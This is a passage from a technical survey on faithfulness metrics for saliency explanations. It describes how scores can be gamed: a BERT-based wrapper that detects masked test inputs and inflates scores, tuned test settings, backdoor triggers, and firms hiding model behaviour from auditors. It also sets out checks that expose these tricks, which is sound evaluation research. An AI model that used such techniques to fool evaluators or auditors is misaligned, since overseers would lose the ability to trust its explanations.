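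Let sⱼ be a map's score for patch j, and let Δ(I) be the change in the network's output when a set of patches I disappears. For any list of sets, one can compute the correlation between the total score of each set and its effect Δ(I). Suppose there is a map s\* that achieves the highest possible correlation for every list of sets. The theorem says that ranking patches by s\* then gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores, and the proof is short:

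1. Take any two sets. If s\* gives the first a larger total, removing the first must change the output at least as much as removing the second. Otherwise a map with the totals the other way round would have a higher correlation on those two sets.
2. The k patches with the highest scores have the largest total of any k patches.
3. Removing them therefore has the largest effect of any k patches. This is true for every k, so no other order has a better deletion score.
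4. Showing only the top k patches is the same as removing all the others, which have the smallest total of any set of that size. The same argument then covers insertion.

Step 4 needs both tests to use the same replacement value, but the standard tests use different ones. The bigger problem is that Guo and colleagues' proposition supposes that an optimal map exists, although they write that they establish its existence.

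The model with two pairs has no such map. It outputs 1 if patches A and B are both present or C and D are both present. Removing A and C changes the output, but removing A and B doesn't. For a map to get the highest correlation on these two sets, it must give A and C the larger total, so C must score higher than B. Removing B and D also changes the output, but removing C and D doesn't, so B must score higher than C, and no map can meet both conditions.

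A perfect map exists if the effect of removing a set of patches always rises with the sum of their scores. In that case, occlusion already ranks the patches correctly, so the theorem is safest to apply to models simple enough for occlusion to suffice.

Guo and colleagues train a network, DeepFaith, to approximate s\*. It first learns to imitate the maps of existing methods, excluding those that score poorly on any of the ten metrics. The training then gradually shifts to maximising the correlation that defines s\*. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, DeepFaith has the best average rank of 15 methods over the ten metrics. But it is only sixth on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.106 against 0.088 for Grad-CAM and 0.078 for integrated gradients. One of the ten metrics is essentially the correlation that defines s\*, and a perfect map would score close to 1 on it. DeepFaith scores 0.031, and no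 method scores more than 0.057.

An experiment on retina scans also counts against the theory. When the network trained only on the correlation, its deletion score was 0.830, worse than all 14 existing methods. When it also trained to imitate existing methods, its score was 0.356. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training that fails to converge, which is plausible. But if the network can reach the ground truth only by first copying Grad-CAM and its competitors, that ground truth isn't much use for judging them.

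### Does the best score define the best explanation?

Zhou and Shah question whether high scores are a good reason to use a saliency method. If the comprehensiveness score measures quality, LIME is just a slow and inexact way of maximising it, and people should use Zhou and Shah's search instead. Otherwise, LIME's high score is no reason to use LIME. They mostly take the first view and recommend their search to practitioners. But they also note that any method can be turned into a metric by scoring explanations on how close they come to that method's output, so LIME would get the best possible score on a metric based on LIME. Winning on a metric therefore means little without a separate argument for the metric. They would rather see evidence that an explanation measurably helps someone, for instance to find a spurious correlation or audit a model for fairness.

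The opposing view is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, though this doesn't always happen. Optimising does harm when an explanation can score well without being faithful and the optimiser has enough freedom to find one that does. Average Drop is so easy to exploit that Fake-CAM does it without any search. L2X trains its explainer together with a predictor network, so the two could learn a code in which a single pixel identified a digit. Ranking 19 words for a fixed model leaves much less freedom, and in that setting the best-scoring explanations look about as good as LIME's or somewhat better.

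For photographs, the second view is better supported. The people who optimise deletion and insertion don't behave as if the best score defined the best explanation. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, keep their network away from single pixels, even though the best scores are presumably there. For text, Hase and colleagues take a sensible middle position. They accept optimising the scores, but only for models trained on masked inputs.

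It also isn't clear which optimum would define a good explanation, because the score depends on the value that replaces deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares saliency methods under nine replacement values and finds that the deletion ranking depends too heavily on this choice to be reliable, for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The insertion ranking is more stable, though less so on the transformer. If the ranking of methods changes with the replacement value, the best map very likely does too, so anyone who defines a good explanation as the optimum must first justify using a particular value, such as grey.

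The optimum is still useful for judging other maps, but nobody seems to have computed it for SHAPE's photographs. On SHAPE's 7 by 7 grid, a greedy search would try 1,225 candidates at two network runs each, less than half the computation needed for SHAPE's 6,000 masks. If the best map it found for the rooster covered the rooster, SHAPE's scattered highlights would be a poor attempt at a high score. A scattered best map would mean that the tests themselves favour maps people can't read.

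## Can a score be raised without changing the explanation?

A faithfulness score depends on the explanation, the model and the settings of the test. Someone can therefore raise the score by altering the model or choosing different settings, without changing which words or pixels are highlighted.

### A model that recognises the test

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores depend on two altered versions of a text, the marked words alone and the text without them. Both look so unlike ordinary writing that a second network can learn to spot them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* uses such a network to build a wrapper, a program that sits around an existing classifier and controls its answers:

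1. Pick a saliency method and mark its top 10% of words in every training text.
2. Train a detector to classify an input as a full text, marked words alone, or the remainder. For the two altered versions, it must also predict which label the classifier gave the full text.
3. In use, if the input looks like a full text, return the original classifier's output.
4. If it looks like marked words alone, return a probability of 1 for the predicted label.
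5. If it looks like the remainder, return 0 for the predicted label and 1 for some other label.

In the paper's example, a classifier rates "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with probability 0.7. Removing the marked words lowers the probability to 0.4, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.3. The wrapper returns 0 instead of 0.4 for the shortened review, which raises the score to 0.7, the maximum for this review.

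Subtracting one score from the other shows why the attack is so effective. In the earlier notation,

comprehensiveness score − sufficiency score = m(r alone) − m(x without r).

The output for the real review, m(x), cancels out, so the combined result depends only on the model's outputs for mangled texts that no user would submit. A developer can set those outputs freely.

The experiments used BERT, a widely used language model, as both classifier and detector. These are the results on film reviews (the Movies dataset), with the sufficiency scores converted so that lower is better:

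| Explanation | Comprehensiveness score, original | Comprehensiveness score, wrapped | Sufficiency score, original | Sufficiency score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random words scored better with the wrapper than any real method did without it. The real methods' sufficiency scores barely changed, partly because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the marked words, which left little room for improvement. It was 77.7% confident without those words, and the wrapper cut that figure to 1.6%.

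The detector was right for 85% to 94% of inputs on Movies, depending on the saliency method. On two of the paper's five datasets, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for altered ones. The paper also reports identical scores for random words on Movies and BoolQ (a set of yes-no questions), so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on either row, since random words also gained at least 0.6 on the other three datasets.

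Attention explanations need only the full text, so the wrapper should leave them intact. LIME, however, runs the model on altered texts to make its explanations, so a wrapper in place at that point could change them. According to the paper, explanations on original inputs are "typically" the same.

The wrapped model does change its answer when the marked words are removed, so in that sense the explanations are faithful to it and the new scores are defensible. But this faithfulness is useless to anyone who wants to know how the model judges real reviews, because it judges them as it did before.

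### Would a wrapper work on images?

Nobody appears to have published this attack on an image classifier, so the claim that it extends to deletion and insertion is an inference. Heo and colleagues altered image networks to change the maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) made a network produce arbitrary maps while keeping its class probabilities the same. The wrapper would instead keep the maps and change the probabilities on masked images.

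An image network can contain the necessary switch. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues attacked feature visualizations, synthetic pictures designed to maximally excite one unit of a network. They added a small circuit that told photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy. The feature visualizations could then show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network still responded normally to photographs and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

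Grey holes in a photograph should also be easy to detect, since all the missing pixels have the same value. Suppose a wrapper around the model returned equal probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes whenever it found such holes. A deletion curve that started at 0.9 would drop to 0.001 at the first step. With 224 steps, any map would then have a deletion score of about 0.003, compared with RISE's real score of 0.1076 on ResNet50. Insertion would be harder to fake, because the wrapper would have to identify the right class from a mostly blurred image.

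This simple version would not affect Grad-CAM's maps, which need only the intact photograph. It would probably ruin the maps of RISE and SHAPE, which query the network on masked images. It would also give every map the same deletion score, so it could make one product look impressive but could not make one saliency method score higher than another. To favour one method, the wrapper would have to recognise the holes left by that method's maps. The text experiments come close to this, since they involve training a new detector for each saliency method.

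The closest published work on images aims to improve explanations, not to fool the metrics. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with a penalty for bad insertion and deletion scores. On 1,000 small photographs, Grad-CAM's insertion and deletion scores both improved for 57.8% of images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. With suitable settings, the network was about as accurate as after ordinary fine-tuning.

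The maps changed too, and Yoshikawa and Iwata regard the new ones as more faithful. They may be right, since the network may have come to rely on fewer and clearer regions. But the penalty also trains the network directly on the test's masked images, which could raise the scores even if the network treated whole photographs as before. They also checked the maps with a metric that hides four random patches and compares the patches' saliency with the resulting loss of confidence. The maps scored better on this metric too, but it also masks the image, so training on masked images could explain that improvement as well.

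### Choosing the settings

Changing the test is easier, and it leaves both the model and the map alone. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat the choice of settings as an attack. Let F(e, a) be the score of explanation e under settings a, with higher scores better, and let A be the set of settings that other researchers would accept as normal. They define two kinds of manipulation:

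- Intra-manipulation picks the a in A that maximises F(e, a), the score of a single method.
- Inter-manipulation picks the a in A that maximises F(e, a) minus the sum of the rival methods' scores.

Set A contains three choices for the number of pixels removed per step, three replacement values (two kinds of random noise, and blur), and the option to normalise the map first, which makes 18 combinations. Ordinary rescaling wouldn't change the order of the pixels, so there may be only nine distinct combinations.

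They tested three saliency methods: plain gradients, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Their score is an area under the deletion curve, so lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, plain gradients score best when uniform noise replaces the deleted pixels, at 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP. When blur replaces them, LRP scores best, at 19.31 against 22.96 for plain gradients.

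Wickstrøm and colleagues report that intra-manipulation improved scores by as much as 130%. Lower scores are better here, and a score that cannot go below zero can fall by at most 100%, so the 130% can't be an ordinary percentage fall. The largest change in their table is from 23.28 to 4.23, a fall of 82%.

Some of that fall is probably due to a change of units. The scores are far above 1, so the areas seem to be measured in steps, not as a fraction of the image. An image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 28 steps at 28 pixels each but 14 steps at 56, which halves the area under a curve of the same shape. If the manipulated score used the larger steps, the two scores would be about 0.83 and 0.30 on the usual scale, which is still a fall of 64% with no change to the map or the network.

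Inter-manipulation doesn't have this problem, because all the methods share the same settings. The clearest case is PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. The best score in each column is in bold:

| Method | Base settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour plain gradients | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | **21.31** | **43.53** | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradients | 23.28 | 47.42 | **19.61** | 19.95 |
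| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | **19.55** |

Each of the three methods can score best, depending on the settings. The reversal between LRP and the other two is large, but plain gradients and KernelSHAP are never more than 0.4 apart in the last two columns, and the table gives no error bars for its 500 images. The attack was weaker on ImageNet, in an experiment that used only 100 photographs. Plain gradients scored best there under every choice of settings, although settings that favoured KernelSHAP cut their lead over it from 3.8 to 0.45.

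Wickstrøm and colleagues took their base settings from earlier papers, and these settings can give misleading results even without an attack. On MNIST, plain gradients have the best score under the base settings but the worst average rank across all combinations of settings. A researcher who copied the base settings from a respected paper would report a clear win for plain gradients and have no reason to doubt it.

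### Replacement values in a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows the same effect in a study that was not designed to favour any method. It tests saliency maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then update every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Gradient Attention Rollout, one of the methods in the study, traces these weights through the layers and uses gradients to pick out what matters for one class.

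These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | **0.346** |
| White | 0.409 | **0.332** | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | **0.323** | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | **0.336** | **0.336** |

Gradient Attention Rollout narrowly beats Grad-CAM when the replacement value is black, Grad-CAM wins when it is white or the darkest value, and the two tie under attention masking. The paper concludes that rankings depend strongly on the replacement strategy, but the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. The change in ranking mainly shows that an author could truthfully name either method as the winner by choosing the replacement strategy.

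With black patches, all six methods in the table score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scores 0.355, so the test hardly distinguishes a good map from a random one. The patches are filled with a value far below any in the scans, which probably pushes the network towards the same answer whatever else is visible. A network that gave every scan the same answer would score about 0.33, because the study averages equally over three classes whose probabilities add up to one. A random map tested with black patches even scores better (0.355) than HiResCAM tested with attention masking (0.417).

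Attention masking removes a patch without putting anything in its place. In an attention layer, a token gives patch j the weight

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ measures how relevant the patch is to that token. To remove patch j, the program sets sⱼ to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. The other weights grow to fill the gap. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. No other token receives any information from the missing patch, so there is no black square to confuse the network.

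Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) had already shown the benefit in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using a similar technique that drops the tokens altogether. When they blacked out image patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", and removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed the prediction about as fast as removing random ones. With a vision transformer and dropped tokens, the prediction changed fastest when they removed the patches ranked highest in LIME's explanation of that model, followed by those ranked highest in LIME's explanation of a second copy trained from a different random start. Removing random patches changed it very little. Retraining the transformer on images with missing patches made hardly any difference, which suggests that it already handled missing patches well.

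A convolutional network needs a full grid of pixels, so it can't leave out pixels the way a transformer can leave out tokens. SHAPE's experiments used only convolutional networks, so attention masking can't show whether its scores came from damage.

Even with attention masking, the evaluator still has choices to make, such as how much of the curve to count. In the MRI study, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tie over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout beats Grad-CAM by 0.110 to 0.117 when only the first 30% of patches removed are counted. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of its test scans correctly, so the methods may rank differently on better networks.

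### When the model is too sure of itself

A classifier's confidence can also distort a deletion score. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that the explanations of fake-face detectors became more faithful as the detectors got better at telling fake from real. A first analysis with deletion curves had given the opposite ranking to every other metric. The ranking compared how well a detector coped with different fake-generating programs, not how well saliency methods performed. Biswas attributes the reversal to saturation, where a competent detector returns a probability so close to 1 that removing parts of the image hardly lowers it at first.

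A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A good detector returns 0.998 for the full image, then 0.982, 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119 as a program removes four patches in order of importance. Its deletion score is 0.73. A useless detector returns 0.55 whichever patches are removed, so its deletion score is 0.55. This lower score looks better, even though no patch affects the detector's output.

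Biswas's replacement metric divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, removes one patch at a time, and takes the rank correlation between the patches' Grad-CAM scores and the resulting changes in probability. Across 20 programs that generate fakes, the metric rose with the detector's competence (r = 0.94). It avoids the effect of the starting level, but occlusion always gets a perfect score on this kind of metric.

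A developer can also exploit saturation through temperature scaling, which is much simpler than a wrapper. It divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. With T = 4, the good detector above would return 0.818, 0.731, 0.622, 0.5 and 0.378. Its deletion score would improve from 0.73 to 0.61, even though the order of patches and the decisions would stay the same.

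Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, since many networks are overconfident. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) corrected the confidence of several image networks and compared deletion curves before and after. To keep the comparison fair, they divided each curve by its starting value. In the made-up example, that would give 0.73 before and 0.75 after, so the apparent improvement would vanish. They still found gains for RISE and another method that works by altering the image, but those methods' maps had also changed.

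### Who gains from a better score?

Researchers who propose new saliency methods have the most obvious motive to raise a score, because they usually have to show that their method beats older ones. They normally test on networks that anyone can download, so a wrapper would be easy to discover. But they also choose the test settings, and they can try several and report the most favourable without breaking any rule. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that this would work, but they don't show that anyone does it on purpose.

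A company that sells a model with built-in explanations controls the model, the saliency method and often the test, and a customer may see only the final score. Even the crude image wrapper would be useful to such a company, because it needs a good score for its own product and doesn't need to beat rival methods on the same network.

Firms under audit may have the strongest motive to raise a faithfulness score. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so it wants an explanation that nobody can challenge. A high faithfulness score would help by making the explanation look objective.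 The paper also points out that the provider can freely change a model's outputs on inputs unlike real data without changing how the model classifies real cases, which is what the text wrapper does.

In the United States, a creditor that turns someone down must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that those reasons must accurately reflect the model's decision. They also prove that any one of the comprehensiveness score, the sufficiency score and a third common metric can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two metrics, so the choice of metric partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup hiding its model's behaviour from a regulator, but don't know whether that will become realistic. Neither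 paper describes a regulator that asks for a deletion score, so the danger still lies mostly in the future.

If an auditor can query the model, Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the provider's explanations and testing the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. A wrapper built to inflate faithfulness scores would not interfere with this test as long as the auditor uses realistic applications, because the wrapper passes those to the original model.

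## Which checks expose an explanation that games the score?

A good deletion score doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, so an auditor needs other tests. Researchers have checked the metrics themselves for consistency, trained models to rely on a known cause, and looked for ways to alter an image without leaving holes in it. An auditor can also run easy controls, such as scoring a random map.

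### Auditing the metric

Psychologists who design questionnaires have a similar problem, since nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety. They ask first whether a test is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. A valid test, one that measures what it is meant to measure, has to be reliable, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, apply this idea to faithfulness metrics. They treat each image as a rater who scores several saliency methods, and they measure reliability in three ways:

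- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the same images get good scores whichever method made the map. It is the average rank correlation between pairs of methods, taken across images.
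- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about the same maps. It is the rank correlation between two metrics' scores for one method's maps.

They tested a small convolutional network on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. One metric was the average drop in confidence over 100 steps of one pixel each, about a tenth of the image. They ran it with the most important pixels first and again with the least important first. Another metric changed one pixel at a time and correlated the drop with that pixel's saliency. These are the values of α without the edge detector:

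| Metric | Average colour as replacement | Random colours as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Adding the edge detector raised the highest α to only 0.48, and researchers often call ratings unreliable below 0.65. So a method's better mean score is weak evidence that its map is better for a given photograph. The metric isn't necessarily flawed, because one method may really explain frogs better and another ships, and α can't separate this from noise.

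Inter-method reliability ranged from 0.13 for single pixels to 0.67 for removal with the most important pixels first. Internal consistency was erratic. For SHAP's maps, the drop in confidence from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with the drop from removing the least important first. A good map should make the first drop large and the second small, so the correlation should be negative if both drops tracked the map's quality (assuming that Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw drops). More likely, the model loses confidence on some images whichever pixels are removed, and a single image's score partly measures how fragile its prediction is.

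The edge detector also exposed a fault in the test that removes the least important pixels first, which is close to the insertion test. It was among the best methods there and beat SHAP, although its map contains no information about the network. It did well because edge maps give low scores to large patches of even colour, and painting over those patches removes little that the network uses.

Psychologists use a fourth measure, whether a test gives the same result twice. Tomsett and colleagues skip it because their saliency methods return the same map every time they are run. RISE and SHAPE draw new random masks on each run, so this measure is probably the most useful of the four for them.

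Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built a tool called MetaQuantus that disturbs the image or the network's weights and watches the metric. If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted label, the scores should barely move. If it is large enough to change the label, they should get worse. The tool averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

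1. after small disturbances, the p-value of a statistical test for a change in the scores
2. after large disturbances, one minus that p-value
3. after small disturbances, the share of saliency methods that keep their rank
4. after large disturbances, the share of scores that get worse

On ImageNet, pixel flipping, the ancestor of the deletion test, averaged 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop with their total saliency, averaged 0.480. They differed most on the third number, with pixel flipping keeping about 71% of ranks and Faithfulness Correlation about 34%. The experiment ranked three saliency methods, and shuffling three methods at random leaves a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so a disturbance too small to change the label altered Faithfulness Correlation's ranking about as much as a random shuffle would. Pixel flipping's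 0.698 is better than it looks, because p-values average about 0.5 when nothing has changed, so even an excellent metric would struggle to score much above 0.875.

MetaQuantus doesn't test a metric against someone who is trying to cheat, because its "adversary" is random noise. In the same experiment, the Complexity metric kept 100% of its ranks, although it computes the entropy of the map without running the network. Average Drop would probably do well too, since it would rank Fake-CAM first nearly every time. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that reliability doesn't imply validity.

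### Planting the cause

If researchers control what a model learns, they can know where the evidence is. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds:

1. Take photographs of two species that are easy to confuse, and give each photograph a new label by flipping a coin. Nothing in the photographs now predicts the label.
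2. Alter every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Leave the others alone.
3. Train a network. Without the alteration it can expect 50% accuracy, so a network that is right over 95% of the time must be using it.
4. Make a saliency map and compute the share of its total saliency inside the altered region. This should be close to 100%.

The coin can also be biased. If a photograph keeps its original label with probability r, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

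Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which passed 95%. None of the five saliency methods consistently put nearly all its saliency in the correct region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there, but that region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40% there. The methods also tended to mark a watermark's presence better than its absence, although a network can use either. The researchers recommend that developers train a network with a planted cause and test their saliency method on it before trusting the method on the real network.

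This makes it possible to check whether the methods with the best faithfulness scores also give correct explanations. Zhou and colleagues don't score deletion or insertion, but they criticise tests of that type for undervaluing redundant features.

The closest comparison is on text, where Zhou and Shah score six explanation methods on an ordinary model of film reviews and also measure how well the same methods find planted words in retrained models. In the last column below, the planted cause was which common word appeared, such as "a" in negative reviews and "the" in positive ones.

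| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency score | Planted sentences found, both labels | Planted word choices found, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 67% | 60% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 72% | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 61% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 60% | 49% |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 72% | 40% |
| Plain gradients | 0.218 | 70% | 50% |
| Random ranking | 0.006 | 25% | 27% |

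Every method beats the random ranking in every column, so the scores separate informative explanations from worthless ones. They are much worse at ordering the informative ones. Plain gradients have by far the lowest score of the six methods but come third on planted sentences, close behind the leaders. Zhou and Shah ran six versions of the planted test, and the rank correlation between the methods' scores and their success ranges from −0.12 to 0.68 across these versions. With only six methods, even 0.68 could be due to chance. The scores and the planted results also come from different models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

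In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) plant a backdoor in a network by training it to return a chosen class whenever an image contains a faint pattern, called a trigger. The network might then classify a stop sign with the trigger as "speed limit". They make a saliency map for "speed limit" and replace the pixels it ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean photograph. A good map ranks the trigger's pixels highest, so the swap restores the ordinary stop sign without leaving grey holes in the image.

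The check measures how far the false class falls and how far the true class recovers. Suppose the network gives the image with the trigger 0.95 for "speed limit" (the false class) and 0.03 for "stop sign" (the true class), and gives the clean photograph 0.01 and 0.94. After the swap, it returns 0.10 and 0.15. The false class has fallen by 0.85 out of a possible 0.94, or 90%, but the true class has recovered by only 0.12 out of 0.91, or 13%. The map has disrupted the wrong answer without restoring the correct one. An ordinary deletion test would record only the fall and count the map as a success.

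Yang and colleagues include the second measurement to guard against maps derived from adversarial attacks, but their combined score weakens this protection because it adds the squares of the two fractions. The lopsided map above scores 0.90² + 0.13², or 0.83, while a map that achieves 60% on both scores only 0.72. Reporting the two fractions separately is more informative. All nine methods Yang and colleagues tested were better at suppressing the false class than at restoring the true one. They left out methods that work by hiding parts of the input, so they report no results for RISE or SHAPE.

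Testing explanations on mosaics takes less work than planting a cause. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two of them from the target class, and measures how much of the map's positive saliency falls on those two. Fake-CAM would get almost exactly half. Any method that drew the same map for both classes in a two-class mosaic would also get half on average, so this is a good test for SHAPE's look-alike maps. The test assumes that the network finds its evidence for a class in the photographs of that class, but a network that recognises cows by grass might find evidence for cows in a photograph of sheep.

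As with planted words, the main limit is that researchers can plant only fairly simple causes, whereas a network may recognise a mastiff from several redundant parts. It's also easy to plant a cause that the model ignores. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models on images whose features had known relative importance. Zhou and colleagues object that a model can always rely on the background alone if the background determines the label, which their coin flips prevent.

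A planted cause, such as a watermark, would be a good test of SHAPE. SHAPE keeps each grid cell with low probability, so it should find a watermark one cell wide but miss a larger one that the network can detect only when all of it is visible.

### Changing pixels without removing them

A backdoor test needs a specially trained network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) propose a test that works on ordinary networks. They replace the usual pixel changes with adversarial perturbations, the faint changes attackers use to alter a prediction. They also score baseline maps as sanity checks, and report that their metric is the only one to pass every check. SmoothGrad did best of the 16 kinds of map they tested.

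This avoids grey blotches, but the regions where a network is most vulnerable to attack needn't be the ones it relies on for a normal photograph. SmoothGrad's win is also a little suspicious, because the method may benefit from resembling the test. It averages gradients, and attackers usually compute their perturbations from gradients. RISE probably benefits from resembling the deletion test in the same way.

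*F-Fidelity* (2024) offers a good way to test a metric. The researchers add increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method, which gives them a series of explainers whose correct ranking they know in advance. They then check whether a metric recovers that ranking. Their own metric, designed to withstand unfamiliar inputs, consistently beat existing ones on images, time series and text.

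The same procedure could settle part of the argument about SHAPE. Someone could add blotchy noise to a RISE map in small steps and record the deletion score at each step. If the score hardly changed until the noise dominated the map, SHAPE's good scores would be weak evidence that its maps are faithful. But a metric that passes this test can still be fooled in other ways, because random noise isn't designed to score well.

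For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains the model to handle missing words, as Hase and colleagues did, and adds a statistical test of whether masked texts are still out-of-distribution for the model. The model, a version of RoBERTa, kept its performance on the paper's 16 datasets. An auditor could ask for a similar out-of-distribution test before accepting any score based on removed words.

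### Cheap controls

The simplest control is a random map. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random orders for every image to get a baseline with a confidence interval. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, a random order scored 0.505 on insertion with attention masking. Three of the six class-specific methods scored between 0.525 and 0.531, which would look respectable without that baseline, but their 95% intervals overlap with the random order's.

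Scoring a trivial map, such as an edge detector's output or a blob in the centre, reveals faults that scoring a random map misses. Each check means scoring one more saliency method, with no training required.

A third control changes the label. Gupta and colleagues' soundness test checks whether a method can support a label the network rejects. A simpler option is to score the prediction with a map made for another class. The breast MRI study did something close to this by averaging each method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512, so most of its advantage came from information about the class. The averaged version also treated negative gradients differently, which may account for some of the change. For a method called GMAR, the score barely moved, from 0.445 to 0.444. SHAPE, whose maps look alike, would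 probably behave more like GMAR.

Error bars are more useful if they describe the difference between two methods on the same photographs. With the 100 photographs and the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed earlier for SHAPE, the standard error of the difference between two methods' means would be 0.028 if they used different photographs. If they used the same photographs and their scores had a correlation of 0.67, the highest that Tomsett and colleagues found between methods, the standard error would be 0.016. On these assumptions, SHAPE's two leads over RISE on ResNet101 (0.056 and 0.062) would be real, and the other four differences between them could be due to chance.

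Because researchers can tune a metric's settings to improve a score, they should disclose those settings as well as run more tests. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist because an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions. A checklist would reveal that a researcher used blur as the replacement value, but not that they tried eight other settings first. Reporting results for several replacement values side by side makes that harder to hide, and fixing the settings before seeing any results would be better still.

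### Matching checks to tricks

In the table below, "yes" means the check exposes the trick or the metric that rewards it. "Shown" means a study has demonstrated this, and "expected" means it rests only on an argument. EVAL-X gets a mixed result for encoding because it caught L2X's single pixels but accepted lists of ten or more typical words. A random map should expose a wrapped model, because removing random words also leaves a mangled text. But the wrapper's designers trained a new detector for random words, so they didn't test whether random words would set off a detector built for LIME.

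| Check | SHAPE | Fake-CAM | Encoding | Wrong-label masks | Wrapped model | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability audit | Unknown | No, expected | No, expected | Unknown | No, expected | Yes, shown |
| Planted cause | Unknown | Yes, expected | Yes, shown | Yes, expected | No, expected | Unknown |
| Removal without holes | Unknown | No, expected | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, expected | No, shown |
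| Separate evaluator (EVAL-X) | Unknown | No, expected | Mixed, shown | Unknown | Yes, expected | Unknown |
| Random map | Unknown | No, expected | Unknown | No, expected | Yes, expected | Yes, shown |
| Trivial map | Unknown | Yes, shown | Unknown | No, expected | Unknown | Unknown |
| Map for another label | Yes, expected | Yes, expected | Unknown | Yes, shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Several replacement values | Unknown | No, expected | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, expected | Yes, shown |
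| Error bars | Partly, expected | No, expected | No, expected | No, expected | No, expected | Partly, shown |
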